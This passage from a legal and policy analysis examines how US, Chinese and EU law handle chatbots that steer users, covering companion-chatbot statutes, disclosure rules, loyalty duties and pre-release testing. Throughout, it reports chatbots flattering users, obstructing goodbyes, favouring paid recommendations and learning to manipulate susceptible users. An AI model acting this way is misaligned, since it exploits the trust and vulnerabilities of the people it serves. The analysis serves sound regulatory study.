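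Even if the output is speech, a First Amendment defence would do little to help the shopping app. The amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, and a paid recommendation is close to an ordinary advertisement. The defence is stronger against a claim that a chatbot was too agreeable, because a court would then have to decide how a chatbot should talk to people.

A company might also claim immunity under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects an online service from liability for information that somebody else provided. It does not protect a company that helped to create the information, so it should not cover a shopping app whose own chatbot writes "this is your best buy". The app would have a better claim to immunity for a seller's product description, and a company like Character.AI could try to claim it for a character profile that a user wrote.

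No appeals court appears to have decided how Section 230 applies to text that a model generates. TNW (2026) reported in June that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots, but that probably overstates how settled the question is, because Character.AI did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Judge Conway to dismiss the Setzer case.

Disclaimers have helped OpenAI in at least one case. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling money, and Walters sued for defamation. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company's warnings about errors meant that a reasonable reader would not have taken the answer as fact. The journalist had also quickly established that the story was false.

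In Air Canada's case, by contrast, a link to the correct policy was not enough. The difference may be that Air Canada's customer was asking the airline about its own fares, while the journalist was using a general tool that came with repeated warnings. The shopping app is closer to Air Canada's chatbot. The woman who bought the vacuum cleaner also needed a warning about the payment, which a notice that a chatbot can make mistakes does not give.

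Companies can also argue that users could have avoided the harm by checking the answer. In US law this is mainly a defence to unfairness claims, and courts have hardly tested it for chatbots. Either side could use the figure the FTC cites on how rarely people check a chatbot's answers. A state could argue that it shows people reasonably rely on chatbots, while a company could reply that users had every opportunity to check and chose not to.

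### How far present law goes

The FTC's past cases support using existing law against companies that make false promises about AI. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF list several besides DoNotPay and Air AI, including cases about the accuracy of a tool for detecting AI-written text and exaggerated claims for facial recognition and weapons screening. In every case the agency objected to what a company had told customers about its product, and none concerned a chatbot that steered its own user.

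The law helps less when a chatbot exploits attachment without saying anything false. If a companion chatbot begs a user to stay, she may lose an hour and feel some distress but lose no money. Under the FTC's 1980 policy on unfairness, emotional harm will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. The agency could argue that manipulation led her to renew a subscription, but it would have to prove the connection.

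Enforcement also depends on somebody suspecting the company. The FTC and the states can demand system prompts and payment records, but the woman with the vacuum cleaner has no reason to complain to them, and few people would sue over $80.

The view that existing law is enough is therefore well supported for hidden payments, at least where the company has promised impartial advice and an agency is willing to investigate. It has much less support for labelled recommendations that still sway most shoppers' choices, or for preferences that nobody intended the chatbot to have. The states' suits could establish whether the law covers flattery that keeps people talking. They could also end in a settlement, like the $18 billion one in August in which Meta agreed to new child-safety measures to resolve the states' claims. A similar deal might make ChatGPT safer for teenagers, but it would leave other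 companies without a ruling on whether a chatbot may lawfully win people's trust through flattery.

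## Whether rules written for chatbots would work better

Legislators could write rules for the kinds of chatbot steering that existing consumer law handles badly. So far, most American states that have acted have focused more on protecting children from companion chatbots, and their laws do little for an adult who asks a chatbot for advice about a loan.

The Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states in its *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026). By late August, 15 states had enacted 16 laws, and California and New York have each enacted another since.

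### Notices and labels

The most common rule requires companies to tell users that the chatbot isn't human. New York's 2025 law on AI companions, reproduced in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), requires this notice at the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and again after every three hours of continuous use. The law covers adults, and the attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations. California and Oregon require the notice only if a reasonable person would think the chatbot was human, according to Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026). Washington State requires it for all users, and every hour for children.

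These notices probably do little to prevent steering. Almost everyone already knows they are talking to an AI, and few people would use a chatbot long enough to see the later reminders. Salvi's book buyers took about 11 minutes, and even Character.AI's users typically spent two hours a day on the app. A Meta chatbot persuaded Thongbue Wongbandue that it was a real woman, and a notice might help someone like him. But a rule like Washington's, which requires companies to stop chatbots from claiming to be human, would help such a person more than timed reminders.

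A label on a paid recommendation is more relevant to steering, but in the bookshop experiment labels barely reduced the chatbot's influence. Labels still have some value because they cost little, and US courts have generally been lenient towards rules that make sellers disclose plain facts about their own products. Such rules are also easier to enforce, because an official only has to show that the label was missing, not that a reasonable user was misled.

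A stronger rule would make the chatbot show the best unsponsored option next to the sponsored one. The woman buying a vacuum cleaner would then see the $180 model as well as the $260 one. Companies could evade the rule by choosing a weak alternative, and they would have a better free-speech objection because picking the "best" rival takes judgement. Researchers could test the rule by adding it to Salvi's experiment.

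### What the companion laws forbid

Several newer laws limit how a companion may behave, not just what its company must disclose. California was slow to adopt such limits. An early version of its first companion law, SB 243, would have banned reward systems that encourage addictive use and required independent audits, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature. An industry coalition led by the trade group TechNet opposed it, and the enacted version contains neither provision. Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed a bill that would have kept children away from any companion foreseeably capable of certain harms, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

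In September 2026, California's governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager in the state who died by suicide in 2025. OpenAI supported it, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). The table draws on the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026), the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), and Gluck's comparison.

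| Law | In force | Wording on attachment (minors only) | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | January 2026 | None | Injured users, for at least $1,000 per violation |
| Oregon SB 1546 | January 2027 | No "simulated emotional distress, loneliness or abandonment" when a user wants to leave | Injured users, for at least $1,000 per violation |
| Washington HB 2225 | January 2027 | No "manipulative engagement techniques" | The attorney general and individuals, under the state's consumer-protection act |
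| New York S9051-B | January 2027 | No "flattery or sycophancy" | The attorney general, for up to $25,000 per violation |
| California SB 1119 | Mostly July 2027 | No "encouraging reliance on the companion chatbot for emotional support" | Prosecutors, for up to $15,000 per child; children who suffer actual harm |

Oregon's rule would forbid a companion from claiming that it needs the user, one of the tactics De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps. But it probably permits the tactic that kept people longest, hinting that the user will miss something, because the companion doesn't express distress or ask for sympathy when it does this. Washington and California also forbid discouraging a child from taking breaks, and a prosecutor could try to apply that ban to these hints.

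Three of the laws restrict flattery in different ways. New York bans it outright, so "Great question!" could be a violation. California bans praise that is "disproportionate to the context", so someone must judge how much praise the child's work deserved. Washington bans excessive praise "designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use", so an official would need evidence of what the design was meant to do, perhaps from records of what the company rewarded in training. Violations of New York's ban are the easiest to prove, but that ban is also the most likely to forbid harmless replies.

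Washington and California also forbid companion chatbots to ask a child for gifts or purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". Advocacy groups accused Replika of a similar practice, although their complaint wasn't limited to children. Under SB 1119, a child can sue over a financial loss only if it exceeds $1,000, so most victims would depend on a prosecutor. Washington's consumer-protection act lets individuals sue only over injury to their business or property, so a teenager who lost sleep but no money couldn't sue under it.

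SB 1119 goes furthest in changing the product itself. By default, a companion chatbot may not remember a younger child's earlier conversations or send a child push notifications, and it must limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. A company that doesn't want to check its users' ages can apply the child protections to everyone, which is the only way the law could affect adults.

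### Speech, cost and missing evidence

The free-speech objection is strongest against New York's law, which forbids chatbots from giving minors outputs framed as the chatbot's "personal opinions". A 17-year-old who asks which of two essays reads better might therefore get no useful answer. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, because states have no general power to decide which ideas children may encounter. Gluck notes that Oregon's limits on what a chatbot may express could also raise First Amendment concerns.

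Defenders can reply that a rule against obstructing a goodbye regulates a sales technique, not an idea. Supporters of regulation take the constitutional risk seriously. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model for state legislators, reuses wording from existing laws and bills and is meant to survive a court challenge. EPIC broadly favoured a Maryland bill, which did not pass, but told legislators in *Testimony H.B. 952 (Chatbots)* (2026) that it needed significant amendments to be "both workable and constitutional".

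Rules for children also burden adults. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that New York companies will have to verify ages by more than one method, including one that doesn't rely on government identification. Adults can't just declare their age. Companies must delete the information afterwards, but the age check may still deter someone who wants to talk privately about her marriage.

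California tried to spare smaller companies by exempting those with less than $500 million in annual revenue from SB 1119's audits until 2032. This addresses the complaint that fixed costs favour the largest firms, but it probably also exempts many specialised companion apps, including some of those that respond most manipulatively when users say goodbye.

No published study appears to have tested whether any of these laws changed how companion chatbots behave, and most of the design limits have yet to take effect. Researchers could run a simple test by repeating De Freitas's farewell messages to the apps before and after 1 January 2027, using accounts registered to 15-year-olds in Oregon and in a state without such a law. With 200 farewells per app each time, as in the original study, they could reliably detect a fall in manipulative replies from 31% to 19%.

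### Adults, banks and shops

New York's 2025 law excludes chatbots that a business uses solely for customer service or to give information about its own products. Oregon's law excludes software used solely for financial services. Both exclusions make sense in a law about companionship, but they exempt a bank's "money guide" and a shop's sales assistant.

New York's new law has a narrower exclusion. It covers any generative AI system that gives ongoing, adaptive replies, and a customer-service chatbot is exempt only if it can't answer questions on other subjects. The law also bars a chatbot from using personal matters that a minor revealed in an earlier session. A company could not store a teenager's worries and use them later to sell her something. But an assistant also could not use her earlier disclosure that she has dyslexia when explaining her homework, and her parents cannot permit it.

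The Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Response Liability Act*, a bill introduced in February 2026, would prevent a company from disclaiming liability if its chatbot's misleading or harmful information caused financial loss. This would help customers like the one in the Air Canada case. It would do less for the woman with the vacuum cleaner, because the chatbot's description was accurate.

### China's rules on emotional dependence

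China has regulated companion chatbots for adults as well as children. In April 2026, five government bodies published measures on human-like AI services, citing emotional dependency, psychological harm and the exploitation of vulnerable users, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The measures, which took effect on 15 July, cover services that offer sustained emotional interaction by simulating human personality and ways of thinking (Chen, 2026, *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*).

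The draft of December 2025 came closer to a ban on steering than any of the American companion laws. It barred companies from using algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or "emotional traps" to lead users into unreasonable decisions. It also barred them from making psychological control or addictive dependence a design goal, and told them not to obstruct users who wanted to leave. (This wording is from the draft, not the final measures.)

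It was unclear whether the draft covered only companion chatbots or almost every chatbot, a question the Carnegie Endowment (2026) considered crucial. The phrase "unreasonable decisions" is also vague, and the regulator that would interpret it enforces censorship. The official aims include national security as well as users' rights. Another country could copy the rule on leaving a conversation, which is specific and easy to check, without giving an agency the power to decide which choices are reasonable.

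### Europe's ban and the law beneath it

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation since February 2025. It applies if an AI system meets all of these conditions:

- It uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- A person therefore makes a decision she would not otherwise have made.
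- The decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It also applies only where significant harm is at least reasonably likely. Companies that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, which do not bind courts, significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The guidelines also mention the harm's severity, duration and reversibility, and the victims' vulnerability. One example is a wellbeing chatbot that pushes users into dangerous exercise, which is prohibited under the guidelines even if the company did not intend it. The ban could therefore cover a preference that a model learned in training. Another example is a system that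 targets advertisements for predatory financial products at desperate people in poor areas. A chatbot that sends someone short of rent to a payday lender could fall under the same ban.

The $80 vacuum-cleaner loss would almost certainly be too small by itself to trigger the ban in Article 5. The article also mentions harm to a group, so a regulator might try to add up the losses of 20,000 buyers. No court appears to have decided whether that is allowed, and no authority appears to have announced a fine for manipulation under Article 5. Critics can fairly say that a ban with such a high threshold will rarely be used. Supporters can reply that a lower threshold would expose ordinary advertising to very large fines, and that EU consumer law already covers lesser harm.

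Under the 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a practice can be unlawful without causing significant harm if it is likely to make the average consumer take a decision she would not otherwise have taken. The directive's list of practices that are always unfair includes showing search results without clearly disclosing paid advertisements or payments for a higher ranking. A court would have to decide whether a chatbot's recommendation is a search result, but the directive defines ranking broadly enough to make that reading plausible.

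The directive also bans aggressive practices, including "undue influence", which means using a position of power over a consumer to apply pressure that significantly limits her ability to decide. Under the Commission's 2021 guidance, the directive protects a consumer's decision to keep using an online service. An official could therefore challenge a companion chatbot that pressures users to stay when they say goodbye, without proving that they lost money. A challenge without such proof would be difficult under the American unfairness test.

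In 2024, the EU's highest court held in a case about Compass Banca, an Italian lender, that the "average consumer" may have cognitive biases. The ruling helps in challenging a chatbot that exploits those biases, although the court did not treat every use of framing as unfair.

The weakness of EU consumer law is that national authorities have to apply broadly worded rules to each new design, usually after the harm is done. The planned Digital Fairness Act could make the rules more specific. The Commission consulted on it in 2025, asking about dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalisation, and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on a text, so the Act could not protect anyone soon.

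### Writing loyalty into law

Few legislators have tried to require a chatbot's company to act in the user's interest. *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, Public Citizen's tracker of state bills, describes North Carolina's SB 624 as a "Duty of Loyalty" measure and lists it only as introduced in 2025. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a federal Senate draft from September 2026 would create a duty of care for AI firms, which means they would have to take reasonable precautions against harm. Such a duty might cover reckless flattery, but a company can take those precautions and still build a chatbot that favours its sponsors.

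To prove disloyalty, an official would have to separate biased advice from merely bad advice. In Lo's housing tests, 39% of the models' recommendations were worse on rent and commute than another flat on the list, although nobody had paid for them. Suppose an auditor found that a listing site's chatbot made such recommendations 39% of the time when no landlord paid, but 55% of the time when the landlords of the worse flats paid. The extra 16 percentage points would be evidence of disloyalty, and the original 39% would fall under the duty of care.

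This comparison requires a payment that the auditor can switch on and off. If the model's preference came from training on sales data, the auditor would need a version of the model from before that training, and the law would have to require companies to keep one. A statute could also put the burden of proof on the company. Courts often do this when a trustee has a conflict of interest in a deal, because the trustee has the records.

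The easiest way to evade a duty of loyalty is to rename the product. A bank could call its "money guide" a sales assistant and change nothing else. That would remove a misleading promise, but judging by the bookshop experiment, customers would probably follow its advice almost as often. Refusing to let companies opt out would fix this, but would also make it unlawful for a shop to have a chatbot that sells its own goods. A sensible compromise would impose the duty on general-purpose assistants and on products that claim to advise, and leave shops' own chatbots to ordinary consumer law.

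Specific prohibitions can achieve part of what a loyalty duty would without requiring anyone to decide what is best for a user. The July draft of the U.S. Congress' *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026) would ban companies from processing chat logs to decide whether to show an advertisement. An investigator could check compliance from the company's code and records. The ban also seems to outlaw OpenAI's current method of choosing advertisements by conversation topic, and OpenAI could respond by offering free users less. But it would not stop a company from paying to be mentioned in a chatbot's answers if the system prompt named the sponsor before the conversation began.

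### What a test before release can show

SB 1119 requires companies to assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially changed companion chatbot. These risks include foreseeable financial harm and severe psychological harm. A company must explain its tests and, if it used only public benchmarks, justify running no others. This requirement is useful because a company can train a model to pass a public test without making it less manipulative outside the test.

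A test can estimate how often a chatbot misbehaves under stated conditions. The wellness app Flourish gave no manipulative replies to 200 farewells, but its true rate could still be as high as about 1.5% (when a test finds no failures, a standard rule of thumb divides three by the number of attempts). If an app with a million farewells a day passed the same test, it could give up to 15,000 manipulative replies daily.

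Random tests are poor at finding manipulation aimed at a few people. In Williams's experiment, the models learned to manipulate only the 2% of simulated users who were susceptible. A test with 50 random users would have a 36% chance of including no susceptible users (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). Testers should therefore include many simulated users who are lonely, in debt or easily flattered, even if such people are a small share of the public.

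A developer cannot test its model with every system prompt that a deployer might write later. A model that gives impartial travel advice in testing may promote a sponsor when a booking site asks it to. The developer can test how readily its model follows such requests, as Wu and colleagues did, but each deployer also has to test the finished product. A test lasting a few weeks cannot show what happens after a user has confided in a companion chatbot for a year.

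OpenAI tested its April 2025 update before release but missed how flattering it made the model. The company's standard evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. A compulsory test for sycophancy might have caught the problem, but failing it would also have had to block the release, even though users rated the update well.

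SB 1119's independent audits start later, with the first due by January 2029 for companies already in the market. The auditor must report whether the company adopted and followed policies to comply with the law, and what testing it did on its safeguards. The audit therefore looks more at the company's records than at how its chatbot behaves. The attorney general can obtain the full report only for cause and must keep it confidential, while the public gets a high-level summary.

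### The federal effort to override the states

President Trump's December 2025 executive order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An order can't cancel a state law by itself, and ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that six months later states were increasingly regulating AI anyway.

Congress could override state laws, and at least two drafts would do so. A draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would pre-empt them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Senate draft that would create the duty of care would also override them. Neither had become law by early December. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, describes Congress as doing little to regulate AI, although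 governors acknowledge that it could do more than they can.

The best argument for a single national law is that the state rules conflict in small, expensive ways. A company that serves both Oregon and Washington has to remind children that they are talking to an AI every three hours in Oregon and every hour in Washington, and the two states use different tests for whether the company should have known a user was a child. Gluck expects that some companies may adopt the hourly notice for everybody. Extending a notice to all users costs almost nothing, but extending New York's ban on opinions and flattery would matter more, and a company might do so nationwide to avoid building a separate product.

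The case against pre-emption depends on what replaces the state laws. A federal law could set a minimum and let states go further, or it could set a maximum. The KIDS Act, which the House has passed, includes a notice every three hours that the chatbot isn't human. If the Act replaced the state laws, their limits on manipulative farewells would give way to a notice that has little evidence behind it. A three-year override that covered companion laws would also suspend them before researchers could learn much about whether they work.

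Trump's order asked for a legislative proposal that would leave state child-safety laws in place. If Congress followed that plan, most of the companion laws might survive, but states would be least able to write new rules on the advice chatbots give adults about loans, treatments, flats or jobs. This is also the area where states have done the least so far.
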